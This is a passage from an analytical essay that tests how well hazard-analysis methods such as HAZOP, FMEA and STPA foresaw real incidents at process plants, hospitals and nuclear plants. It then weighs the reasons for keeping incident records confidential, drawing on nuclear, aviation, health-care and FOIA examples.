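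Coverage also depends on which incidents are counted as within the analysis's scope. Gilmore and Rowbottom found that their FMEA had not predicted 13 of 38 incidents, a coverage of 66 per cent. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. If only those nine were out of scope, coverage would be 25/29, or 86 per cent. Either scope is defensible, since a delay can harm a cancer patient, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the higher figure.

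Finally, coverage has no penalty for false alarms. A team could reach 100 per cent by listing everything that could conceivably go wrong, but engineers would not learn from the list where to start. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite FMEAs of radiosurgery with between 86 and 409 failure modes. The longest took an estimated 258 hours of work, while their own list of 36 took about 30. A fair comparison has to take this time into account.

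False alarms are harder to count than hits because a failure mode that matches no incident may still be possible. In the stereotactic study, 43 of the 63 failure modes matched no incident. Some may be rare, and safeguards may be preventing others. Independent experts could examine a random sample of the unmatched entries and judge how many describe something that could really happen. Researchers could also compare methods on, say, the 20 entries that each team considered most important. Teams would then have no reason to pad their lists, and the comparison would also test their priorities.

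### A checklist for a fair test

No study described here meets all of these conditions, and some are expensive. The first three cost little beyond planning.

1. Before the test, write down the system, the period, the kinds of incident in scope and what will count as a full or partial match.
2. Include every incident in scope or draw a random sample. Do not select incidents according to which method missed them.
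3. Have the analysts hand in a final list before anyone on the project compares it with the incident records.
4. Restore the documents to their state before the incidents, and remove later safeguards from the drawings.
5. Choose analysts and facilitators who do not know the incidents, and ask them afterwards what they had heard or guessed.
6. Mix in some systems without a known incident, so that the analysts cannot assume there is something to find.
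7. When comparing methods, use several teams for each, with similar experience, the same documents and the same amount of time.
8. Let at least two judges match the lists to the incidents independently, without knowing which method produced which list, and report how often they agreed.
9. Report the number of entries, the hours of work and the share of a sample of unmatched entries that independent experts consider credible.
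10. Give the number of incidents and a confidence bound along with the coverage, and describe every miss and its severity.

The second and fourth conditions will be the hardest for outside researchers to meet, because they require a company's full incident records and its old drawings.

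## What have tests against real incidents found?

Most researchers who have compared hazard analyses with real incidents report that the analysts foresaw, or would have foreseen, 55 to 70 per cent of what went wrong. Those figures come from Finnish process plants, English hospitals and radiotherapy departments, and they help little in choosing a method. A few tests on single events at nuclear and chemical plants are more relevant to that choice. Supporters of STPA cite them as evidence that HAZOP and FMEA are no longer enough where software controls the plant.

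### Finnish process plants in the 1980s

Suokas studied HAZOP and work safety analysis, in which an analyst divides a job into steps and looks for ways each step could injure the worker. Both methods produced plenty of information that could help prevent accidents. But when he compared the results with other analyses and with actual accidents, he found obvious gaps in the causes the analysts had identified.

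Suokas thought one of the main reasons was that the search procedures are closer to rules of thumb than to an algorithm. For example, two HAZOP teams that apply the same guide word may think of different causes. He proposed better search procedures, more training and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. He regarded his results as only a basis for further work, because he had been short of time and resources.

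Three years later, Suokas and Pyy measured the gaps. They judged which contributing factors in their 69 past incidents would have been identified by each of four methods: HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and the management oversight and risk tree (MORT). In action error analysis, the analyst asks what would happen if an operator omitted or bungled each step of a task. MORT is a large ready-made chart of things that can go wrong in how an organisation controls its work.

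| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All types | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misjudgements of what the process was doing. Suokas and Pyy wanted new methods for identifying these misjudgements, and more detailed analysis of important human tasks. Leveson makes much the same complaint 38 years later, arguing that people who supervise automated plants often do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system, not just through random slips.

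The 55 per cent refers to contributing factors, so it does not show how many incidents an analysis would have prevented. Suppose an incident has three contributing factors, and analysts have an independent 55 per cent chance of identifying each. They will identify all three 17 per cent of the time and at least one 91 per cent of the time. They would prevent most such incidents if removing any one factor were enough, but little more than half if one factor mattered far more than the others.

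The figure of 55 per cent probably overstates how well the methods work in ordinary practice, because the judges knew what had happened and assumed that somebody had applied the methods to the whole plant. The study is also too old to show how well the methods work on plants where software makes many of the decisions.

### Missed doses in two hospitals

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, used finished analyses, so they didn't have to guess what a team would have found. In 2009, two teams at large teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics whose blood levels staff have to monitor. The researchers then searched the trust's incident database for the previous three years and found 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 of them within the scope of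 the analyses.

The teams had foreseen 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59 per cent. With so few incidents, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 39 to 77 per cent. Of the nine they missed, two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration and seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database. If either team had added a row for omitted doses, coverage would have risen to 20 out of 22, or 91 per cent. A HAZOP team would probably have added that row, because the guide word "no" would have prompted them to consider "no dose".

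The teams overlooked omitted doses even though they understood the work. One of the researchers followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks and saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. Perhaps staff had become so used to late and missing doses that they no longer thought of them as failures. Checking the incident database could have corrected the oversight, and Shebl and colleagues recommend that FMEA teams use such records as well as their own experience.

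Colleagues from outside the teams could also have helped. The researchers sent the finished analyses to 56 other staff, but only three replied. One of them, a senior doctor, noticed that the teams had left out important failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

The teams' estimates of frequency and severity did not match the database either. They expected most of the failures to happen again at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may still have been right, because hospital staff report so few errors. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which voluntary reports picked up only 1 per cent of prescribing errors. If each occurrence has a 1 per cent chance of being reported, an error that happens monthly for three years has a 70 per cent chance of never appearing in the database.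 As for severity, the person filing a report usually knows that the patient was unharmed, but an FMEA team has to consider how much harm the same error could have caused.

Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, since a score of 8 is worse than a score of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both give a product of 192. Raising each severity score by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216, although there is no reason to think that the first failure has become so much more urgent.

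Potts and colleagues also compared the very different lists from their FMEA and SWIFT teams at the warfarin service with risks the service already knew about from root cause analyses and staff interviews, and found little overlap. Coverage in the radiotherapy studies was 61 to 68 per cent, close to the figures from the hospitals and the Finnish plants, but the resemblance is partly a coincidence. Suokas and Pyy counted contributing factors, while the medical researchers counted incidents or reports. In the trust's database, a single type of incident made a difference of 32 percentage points to coverage.

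### The fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of HAZOP and STPA so far. It covered the system that removes carbon dioxide from process gas at a fertiliser plant. A team of specialists had carried out a HAZOP on this system before the plant went into operation. The facilitators had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for omissions. The HAZOP produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop an unsafe operation), alarms, control actions and procedures.

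The plant later had a hydrogen fire. It began when the methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. A valve should then have cut off the supply of seal gas, which keeps process fluids from leaking out around a moving shaft. Nobody had required this, and the HAZOP team had not noticed the omission.

A second team then analysed the same system with STPA. According to Leveson, its members knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant went into operation. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrections the company made after it. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the system less well. If "time" means the length of the sessions, the STPA took less than a quarter of the person-hours.

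The way the two methods work may explain why STPA would help with this kind of flaw. A HAZOP team starts from what the designers intended and asks how the plant could deviate from it. If the designers never intended the valve to close, a valve that stays open is not a deviation. An STPA team lists the commands in the system and asks when it would be dangerous for each to be missing. For "close the seal gas valve", the team might answer "when the methanator trips". Jamal and colleagues concluded that the HAZOP had paid too little attention to missing functions, conflicting commands, missing feedback and operators' mistaken beliefs about the automation. Both teams found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked valve.

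But the comparison favored STPA, because the HAZOP was done before the fire and the STPA after it. The researchers seem to have chosen the plant because of the fire, and if so, they already knew that the HAZOP had missed it. Because of that miss, the STPA team could not do worse than the HAZOP team. The STPA team could also ask people about the system who may have known about the fire, and even a careful answer can reveal something. Leveson gives the number of actions from the HAZOP but not the number of recommendations from the STPA, so it is hard to judge how many a reader would have had to go through to find the important one.

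### The pump that switched itself off

The other blind test concerned a pump at a nuclear plant. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had been comparing hazard analysis methods for digital control systems. In 2013 its team described the test to a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose experts advise the NRC, and the NRC published the transcript.

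The pump belongs to the high-pressure coolant injection system, which forces water into the reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives it. An admission valve lets steam through to the turbine, and a governor valve controls the turbine's speed. Software operates the governor valve, and two of its rules matter here:

- When the admission valve is 17 per cent open, a switch sends an "enable" signal, which tells the software that somebody wants the pump to run.
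- If the turbine reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) before the enable signal arrives, the software treats this as a leak of steam through the admission valve and closes the governor valve to protect the turbine.

Each rule is sensible by itself. From a standstill, the turbine cannot reach 1,000 rpm before the admission valve is 17 per cent open, so the second rule never interferes with a normal start. But during a routine test, the turbine was already turning.

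| | Normal start | Start during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine beforehand | Standing still | Turning at about 700 rpm because the closed admission valve leaked |
| Governor valve beforehand | Closed | Wide open, after earlier maintenance work |
| What happens first | The enable signal arrives | The turbine reaches 1,000 rpm |
| What the software does | Runs the turbine up to speed | Closes the governor valve and stops the pump |

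The governor valve was open because the software would reset it only after the turbine had slowed to a much lower speed, which the leak prevented. The operators could not see this because their display showed water flow but not turbine speed. They tried to start the pump two or three times, and it shut itself off each time. In a real emergency, the software would have protected the turbine and put the reactor at risk.

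Bruce Geddes, a consultant on the EPRI team, gave a block diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine at MIT without telling them about the event. Two or three days later they sent back a list of ways the system could misbehave. Geddes recognised the cause of the event on the list and told them they could stop. He had no obvious reason to favour STPA. He told the subcommittee that he had been sceptical when he went to his first MIT workshop on it two years earlier.

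The event is a less clear example of an accident in which nothing broke. When Geddes said that everything had behaved as designed, Dennis Bley, a member of the subcommittee, replied, "Except for the steam admission valve." Thomas answered that the designers knew valves leak and had provided three partly for that reason, so the surprise was that a leak could make the system turn itself off. The valve was faulty, as Bley said, so the heading "No Component Failures" in Thomas's slides, *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), goes too far. Thomas was still right about what needed correcting, because a new valve would have left the two rules in conflict and the problem would have returned when that valve leaked.

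It is also debatable how closely the STPA results matched the event. The 2018 slides show one page of these results, which lists 14 possible causes. One is that the enable signal arrives too late after the admission valve opens, perhaps because the switch is set too high. That describes an important part of what happened. But the page does not mention a leaking valve or a turbine that is already turning. Its causes are also for a different unsafe command, opening the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast. In the event, the software closed the valve. The full list was longer and may have contained a closer match. Geddes thought it did, but he already knew what had happened. A second judge who had not followed the project would have made the result more convincing.

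Geddes also told the subcommittee that neither an FMEA of the components nor a fault tree would have revealed the problem. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. His claim about fault trees is weak, because EPRI's fault tree for this system stopped at the governor valve and did not continue into the software. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describe the exercise as a blind study of multiple methods, but in the 2013 account only the STPA analysts were blind. Geddes's team worked on the examples for the other methods and knew about the event.

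### A dropped screw and EPRI's conclusion

EPRI's comparison also included an event that HAZOP helped explain. It happened in the system that pumps cooling water through a plant's condenser, where steam from the main turbine turns back into water. The controls had a backup for each important part. When a communication module failed, technicians dropped a screw while replacing it. The screw short-circuited the backplane, the circuit board that the modules plug into, and disabled the second communication module. This cut the two halves of the control system off from each other. Valves that received no signal closed automatically, too few pumps were left for full power, and the plant shut down.

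The EPRI team's FMEA had missed this. The team recorded in the worksheet that if the first controller failed, the standby controller would take over with no effect on the system, and the analysis ended there. The fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control components would stop the plant, which surprised the team. In the HAZOP, they then applied the guide word "no" to the signal from the communication modules and thought of a failed backplane, which could disable both members of a pair. Geddes said that people with 30 years' experience had left the backplane failure out of the FMEA.

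The team already knew about the event and wanted to see whether another method would find it, so the test was not blind. They also needed an experienced HAZOP facilitator from Rolls-Royce, who took them through the method at least twice. Still, the example counts against the idea that HAZOP is useful only for pipes and tanks.

John Stetkar, another member of the subcommittee, thought the FMEA's failure had more to do with the analysts than with the method, since nothing had prevented them from asking what would happen if the standby controller was broken too. He also noticed that the team's table for the fault tree, part of a published example meant to teach engineers how to use the method, omitted the possibility that two normally closed valves might open by themselves. Dave Blanchard, who had worked on the fault tree, believed the tree included this possibility but could not explain why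 the table did not.

By November 2014 EPRI had compared six approaches. According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee* (2015), EPRI's team reported that no single method was sufficient and analysts had to combine several. The main ones were event trees (diagrams of what can follow from an initial failure), STPA, and two forms of FMEA, one starting from the system's functions and the other from its components.

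EPRI later made STPA part of HAZCADS, its own procedure for analysing digital control systems. EPRI's *Risk informed design* (2022) calls STPA "an efficient and proven method" and refers to several workshops and experiments. EPRI's adoption of STPA counts in the method's favour, because EPRI did not invent it and had looked at the alternatives. But EPRI did not adopt it as a replacement for all other methods, and HAZCADS also uses fault trees.

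### Is STPA better than HAZOP?

The two blind tests are good evidence that STPA can find serious flaws that other analysts have overlooked, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so. Suppose an engineer thinks STPA would catch either 90 or 60 per cent of the incidents that HAZOP teams miss, and considers the two equally likely. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the true figure is 90 per cent, so one success should raise her confidence in that figure from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second to 69 per cent.

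Twelve successes in a row would raise it to 99 per cent, and Thomas has mentioned more than a dozen nuclear cases. But this reasoning holds only if people would also have told her about the failures. If a team tries STPA on an old incident, finds nothing and never mentions it, the successes she hears about are much weaker evidence. The number of successes therefore matters less than whether someone recorded every attempt.

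Either figure would be a good reason to add STPA to a HAZOP, since even 60 per cent of the missed incidents is a lot. To justify dropping HAZOP, STPA's supporters would need a test in which HAZOP could outperform STPA.

Neither test seems to have been independent of STPA's supporters. Leveson developed the method, and Thomas carried out the analysis in the pump test and appears to have co-written the fertiliser study. But Leveson also calls HAZOP very powerful, and she points out that published comparisons could make STPA look worse than it is, because the HAZOP team usually consists of experts, while the STPA team is often new to its method and does the analysis badly.

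The best evidence for STPA in the fertiliser study may be how little effort it took. A smaller team with less knowledge of the plant found the cause of the fire in less than half the time the HAZOP took. Knowing that the HAZOP had missed the cause does not explain that difference. STPA may have helped by directing attention to commands and feedback, where the flaw was. Or the team may have been unusually good, since its members had more than ten years' experience with STPA. A company whose engineers are new to the method should not expect to save as much effort.

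The NRC's experience supports this caution. In 2021 Thomas reported on STPA seminars and workshops for 59 NRC staff. He concluded that they could learn the ideas, but that they needed practice under an expert facilitator as well as reading and presentations. In their own section on what remained uncertain, the staff were most concerned that a company might apply for a licence largely on the grounds that its STPA had found every significant hazard. They did not yet have criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent or the results good enough, and they wanted to work on a real project first.

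An engineer can use STPA to look for more hazards without settling these questions. The NRC staff worry about safety cases that rely on STPA having found every hazard. The tests do not support the claim that STPA, HAZOP or any other method does so.

### Do HAZOP teams study the wrong conditions?

HAZOP practitioners argue that the method is sound, but that teams miss incidents because they usually study only normal operation. Most of the missed scenarios, they say, come from start-up, shutdown and maintenance. If they are right, the remedy is to apply the guide words to those conditions too, perhaps step by step through the operating procedures, as JXTG did at some of its refineries.

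The individual cases fit this well. The hydrogen fire followed a trip of the methanator. The coolant pump failed in a routine test after its governor valve had been left open during maintenance, and the cooling-water system failed while technicians were repairing it. At Moerdijk the reactor exploded during the heating phase of a restart, a phase the 1997 review had left out. Suokas and Pyy also found maintenance errors among the hardest factors to identify.

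However, these cases show mainly that unusual conditions are dangerous, not that a HAZOP team would have found the problem if it had studied those conditions. At Moerdijk, the mistaken belief about the catalyst would probably have kept a runaway reaction off the worksheet anyway. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant does not seem to have ignored abnormal conditions, since many of its 436 actions concerned interlocks and alarms. Suokas and Pyy assumed that analysts had covered the whole plant, and still judged that the methods would have missed about half of the human factors and a third of the physical ones.

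The reply is probably right about some of the missed incidents. A HAZOP team that examined a methanator trip line by line would have a fair chance of asking why seal gas was still flowing. A team that applied the guide word "late" to the enable signal in the pump's control system could have found the conflict between the two rules, much as the EPRI team got to the backplane by applying "no". But if teams routinely leave such conditions out, they will keep missing these incidents, even if the method could find them given more time.

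The fertiliser plant would be a good place to test the reply, because the researchers have already assembled the information available before the fire. A new HAZOP team that had not heard about the fire could study the methanator trip using the same documents and number of hours as the STPA team. If it found the missing requirement for the seal gas valve, the original team's choice of conditions would most likely explain the miss. If several teams failed to find it, Leveson's explanation would look much stronger.

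## Why are incident records kept confidential, and who may see them?

A new team could repeat the blind test at the fertiliser plant only with the company's drawings, its HAZOP sheets and its account of the fire. Outsiders can rarely get such documents for any plant. The people who hold them refuse for several reasons, only some of which improve safety.

### Four reasons for confidentiality

Suppose the owner of the solvent tank has written a full record of the near miss. It names the operator, who had skipped an earlier check of the gauge. It also gives the solvent's recipe, describes how anybody who opens a certain cabinet could silence the alarm, and quotes an email from a year earlier in which an engineer asked for a new alarm. The owner could have a different reason for withholding each of these details.

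Leaving out the operator's name helps safety. She may be the only person who knows that the tank nearly overflowed, and if she expects punishment, the incident may never be recorded. This justifies withholding her name, but not what happened to the tank.

Keeping quiet about the cabinet also serves safety, at least until the owner has fixed the weakness. This is roughly why SSG-50 leaves out security incidents. The IAEA explains that a convention on protecting nuclear material makes some of the information confidential, although many of the guide's recommendations would suit such incidents too. According to the NRC's *Task Force Report*, the agency used to publish more than the law required but became more careful after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But other owners of the same alarm need exactly the information an attacker would want. Somebody should therefore warn those owners privately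 and quickly, and publish the record once the weakness is fixed.

The recipe is a trade secret, and hiding it protects the owner from competitors. Hiding it also helps safety, but only indirectly, because a company that fears losing its secrets may refuse to share anything. An editor can often remove the recipe and keep the lesson about the alarm. That would have been much harder at Moerdijk, where the change in the catalyst's composition was a large part of the lesson.

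The engineer's email could cost the company money in court and embarrass it elsewhere. It is also the most instructive part of the record, because it shows that somebody had noticed the problem and that the company did nothing. Defenders of secrecy argue that engineers write more frankly when they don't expect a lawyer to read their words. That is plausible, but secrecy also protects a company that doesn't intend to learn from incidents. A company that only wants to avoid embarrassment can give trade secrets or staff privacy as its reason for withholding records.

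### Nuclear databases for authorised users

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), a database of events at nuclear power plants. *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (NEA and IAEA, 2020) describes how it works. Reporting is voluntary, and each of the 35 participating countries appoints a national co-ordinator to report events that he or she thinks are of international interest. Users receive passwords according to their need to know, and the public has no access. The stated reason is that the restriction "encourages openness within the nuclear community".

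Regulators and their technical advisers are the main users. Operators, designers and universities can also get access, but the IAEA lets each national co-ordinator decide how widely to share a report within the country.

Everyone else gets only a summary called the Blue Book, which normally appears every three years. Countries submitted 246 reports between 2015 and 2017, and the Blue Book for those years describes six of the events individually. It condenses the rest into general lessons, for instance that operators should develop and maintain a questioning attitude. A hazard analyst can't do much with these lessons, because she would want to know details such as which valve stuck and what the operators believed at the time.

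The IAEA's system for research reactors is even more restrictive. *The IAEA Incident Reporting System for Research Reactors*, a set of slides by the US co-ordinator, Hardesty, names operators, regulators and designers as the system's intended audience. However, only co-ordinators, their deputies and some IAEA staff can open the database, so everyone else relies on published summaries. The first summary covered events reported up to September 2014, and volunteers were still assembling the second in 2022. A designer might therefore still have been waiting in 2022 to read about an event from 2015, unless a co-ordinator had passed on the details.

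The industry also has its own networks. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and all of them belong to it. INPO collects frank comments from plant employees, analyses events and sends its reports to members, some other companies in the industry and the NRC. Nobody may pass a report on without INPO's consent. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) runs a similar exchange for its members in the United States and other countries.

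### Critical Mass and Argus Leader

INPO's condition led to a long court case. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, but it has nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports, and the NRC refused. In a letter withholding INPO's event reports, the agency argued that INPO supplied them voluntarily and in confidence, and that releasing them would make such information harder to get in future.

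At the time, courts applied a 1974 test that treated business information as confidential if its release would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the trial court sided with the NRC twice, and each time a panel of appeal judges sent the case back for better evidence that disclosure would do any damage. The first time, they asked exactly how the quality of the reports would suffer.

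The full appeals court then took the case and changed the rule by seven votes to four. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (D.C. Circuit, 1992) kept the 1974 test only for information that the government requires people to provide. Information provided voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this condition, so the NRC could withhold them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

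The decision did not establish that secrecy makes reports more candid, though it is sometimes useful to people who argue that it does. Two panels had found the evidence insufficient, and the new rule made the evidence unnecessary. The rule also gives great weight to the supplier's habits, so the more consistently an industry withholds a type of record, the stronger its legal claim to keep withholding it.

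Critics could add that the reports were voluntary only because the NRC chose not to use its power to demand such information. This is a fair point about the facts in the reports, such as when a pump failed. It is weaker for the employees' frank comments, such as that everybody distrusted the pump, because an agency can hardly force employees to share such opinions.

The Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much money individual shops received through a federal food-aid programme. Six justices held that commercial information is confidential where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). Three justices dissented in part. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive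 harm, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Confidential Commercial or Financial Information Is Exempt from FOIA* (2019).

INPO had already won, so the ruling matters more for reports that companies must file. If the tank's owner had to report the near miss to a federal agency and a newspaper asked for the report, the old test would usually have required the agency to argue that competitors could exploit it, which is difficult when the report concerns a stuck alarm. Now it may be enough that the owner keeps such reports private and the agency promised to do the same.

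Agencies have some control over the outcome because they can choose whether to promise confidentiality. The Court did not decide whether information could be confidential without that promise, but an agency that announces in advance that it will publish every report has plainly not made it. Congress also amended the Act in 2016 so that agencies may withhold a document only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects or if another law forbids disclosure. Judges have disagreed about what that requires for business information.

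### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, says the crash led to the first reporting system in the United States.

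The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it, because pilots might not want to confess to the agency that can take away their licences. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA's involvement would ensure anonymity and so increase the flow of information.

The ASRS report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use these details to ask questions, then tears off the strip, stamps it with the time and returns it as a receipt. According to Johnson's *Incident Reporting Schemes*, NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. With the same two exceptions, the FAA may not use the report to punish anybody. Staff also remove company names and other identifying details, and anyone can then search the de-identified accounts online. The IRS, by contrast, restricts access to the whole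 report.

EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting a legal duty and restricts who may see the reports. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their employers pass the reports to the national authority, which removes personal details and sends the data to a central European repository. Aviation authorities and accident investigators can search the repository directly. A manufacturer, an airline or a university that studies aviation safety must apply for access, and normally receives only information related to its own equipment, operations or field of work. The public gets an annual safety review with aggregated data. Member states may also publish anonymised reports.

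The regulation forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, except after wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. States must not start proceedings over unintentional breaches of the law that they learned about only from a report. National criminal law takes precedence over this rule, however, so it may not reassure controllers in countries with strict criminal laws.

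### Health care, chemicals and offshore work

American hospitals worry mainly about lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an incident to a patient safety organisation, which collects analyses from many hospitals and looks for common problems. The analysis then becomes privileged. With narrow exceptions, a patient who sues cannot obtain it or use it in court, and anyone who knowingly discloses it in identifiable form risks a fine. The patient's medical record is not privileged, so a hospital cannot hide the basic facts by sending them to the organisation. Other hospitals and researchers may see versions that do not identify patients, staff or hospitals.

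The Act distinguishes voluntary records from required ones, much as the appeals court did in Critical Mass. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that reports that state law requires hospitals to keep do not become privileged when a hospital also sends them to a patient safety organisation.

Chemical and offshore companies have access to several systems with quite different rules:

| System | Who supplies the records | Who can read them |
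|---|---|---|
| eMARS, run by the European Commission | EU governments, which must report major accidents; some other countries, voluntarily | Anyone, but the published entries do not name the company |
| Process Safety Incident Database of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body | Member companies | Participating members, without the name of the company that had the incident |
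| SafeOCS, run by the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Offshore oil and gas companies, which report near misses and equipment failures | The Bureau's staff and the experts who work for it; the public gets aggregated reports |

SafeOCS separates learning from enforcement more strictly than ASRS does. It relies on a law written for official statistics, under which staff who disclose an identifiable report can go to prison, even if they give it to the offshore safety regulator. That should reassure companies, but it also means the regulator might read in an annual report that a certain kind of valve keeps failing and be unable to find out which platforms have it.

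The engineer responsible for the solvent tank could search eMARS today. If her company belonged to CCPS, she could also look for near misses, which governments seldom report to eMARS. A small firm outside CCPS can't look up near misses through CCPS, even though it probably has fewer incidents of its own to learn from.

### Does confidentiality bring in more reports?

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law required the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines criticized the authority, and accident investigators stopped giving it additional information. According to Christensen, a director at the authority, it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

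Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out the terms. Controllers, pilots and others must report specified events or face a fine. If they report within 72 hours, they are immune from prosecution and disciplinary measures, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. The reports are exempt from the freedom of information law, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality commits an offence. At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, the supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. An employer can still retrain a controller or take her off duty if the report shows that she is no longer competent.

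Denmark presented early results from its reporting system in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent. In 2002 the Danish authority received 3,617 reports in total. About 24 per cent of them concerned air traffic control, and many of these were of a type that nobody had reported before.

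These figures show that the new law as a whole worked well at bringing in reports, but not how much of the increase came from secrecy, because Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy at the same time, and also issued new forms and lists of what to report. Some of the increase may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If reports about flight operations had halved after 1996 and stayed at that level, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them to only 88 per cent of their old level.

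The fall after 1997 is better evidence about secrecy, because the authority could no longer keep reports private while the other rules apparently stayed the same. But the comparison covers only two years, and Christensen gives no absolute numbers. A published report can also lead to a prosecution, so pilots may have feared prosecution more than publicity.

A Dutch case suggests that fear of prosecution can by itself greatly reduce reporting, although it too is a single case. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Schiphol in poor visibility because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to the journalist Moxon, Dutch controllers then filed 50 per cent fewer incident reports.

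Reports can also increase for other reasons. FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol most concerned about lack of reporting culture in some member states* puts the number of runway incursion reports in Europe (cases of an aircraft, vehicle or person being on a runway without permission) at 55 in 1999 and 543 in 2004. This rise was much steeper than Denmark's and occurred across countries with different laws. According to the journalist Learmount, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, attributed a later rise to a better reporting culture rather than more incursions. Campaigns and training may therefore explain part of the Danish increase.

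Confidentiality also does not guarantee a steady supply of reports. The IRS has always restricted access, but it received 231 reports in 1985 and only 77 in 2018. Its early guidelines set an expectation of at least one report per reactor per year. With about 450 reactors in the world in 2018, 77 reports amount to one per reactor about every six years. Better-run plants and stricter selection could explain some of the decline. The NEA and IAEA warn against treating the number of reports as a measure of safety, and the same caution applies to using it as proof that confidentiality works.

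More reports are also not necessarily better reports, because a count does not show whose mistakes are being reported. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, observes in *Reporting culture* that people start by reporting other people's mistakes and report their own organisation's only once they trust that they will be treated fairly.

Reports may also lead to no change. Denmark's reports revealed many potential runway incursions, so the authority ran a campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen sees this as a gradual improvement, and he may be right if the campaign first made pilots report more and then made them more careful. But pilots could also have lost interest in reporting, and only an independent count of incursions would show which happened. Danish health care had less success in turning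 reports into changes. The Danish Society for Patient Safety complains in *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* that the system puts too much emphasis on reporting and too little on acting on the reports.

The evidence supports protecting reporters from punishment and exposure, but there is much weaker evidence that the events themselves must stay secret. ASRS publishes its de-identified accounts and was still receiving about 30,000 reports a year in the early 2000s, according to PSQH, a magazine on patient safety. Nobody knows how many it would have received if it had published nothing, but there is little evidence in that figure that publication deterred pilots from reporting.

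### The case for publication

The strongest practical argument for publishing incident records is that nobody can predict who will need them. A co-ordinator can forward a report to the people she thinks of, but the engineer who needs it may work in another industry or may not have started her career yet. Researchers who want to test a hazard analysis against past incidents need complete sets of records, which outsiders can seldom get from a members' database.

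Outside readers can also correct an investigation. Shell's investigators probably misidentified the cause of the runaway at Nanhai, and a chemist at another company might have questioned their conclusion if Shell had published the temperatures. She might also have missed the problem, but publishing them would have done Shell little harm.

Suppose that publication would halve the number of reports, as disclosure seems to have done in Denmark, and that the lost reports are as useful as the others. A confidential system then spreads more lessons than a public one only if each report reaches more than half of the people who could use it. IRS reports may reach that share of nuclear regulators, but reports in the research reactor database almost certainly don't reach that share of designers, who cannot open it.

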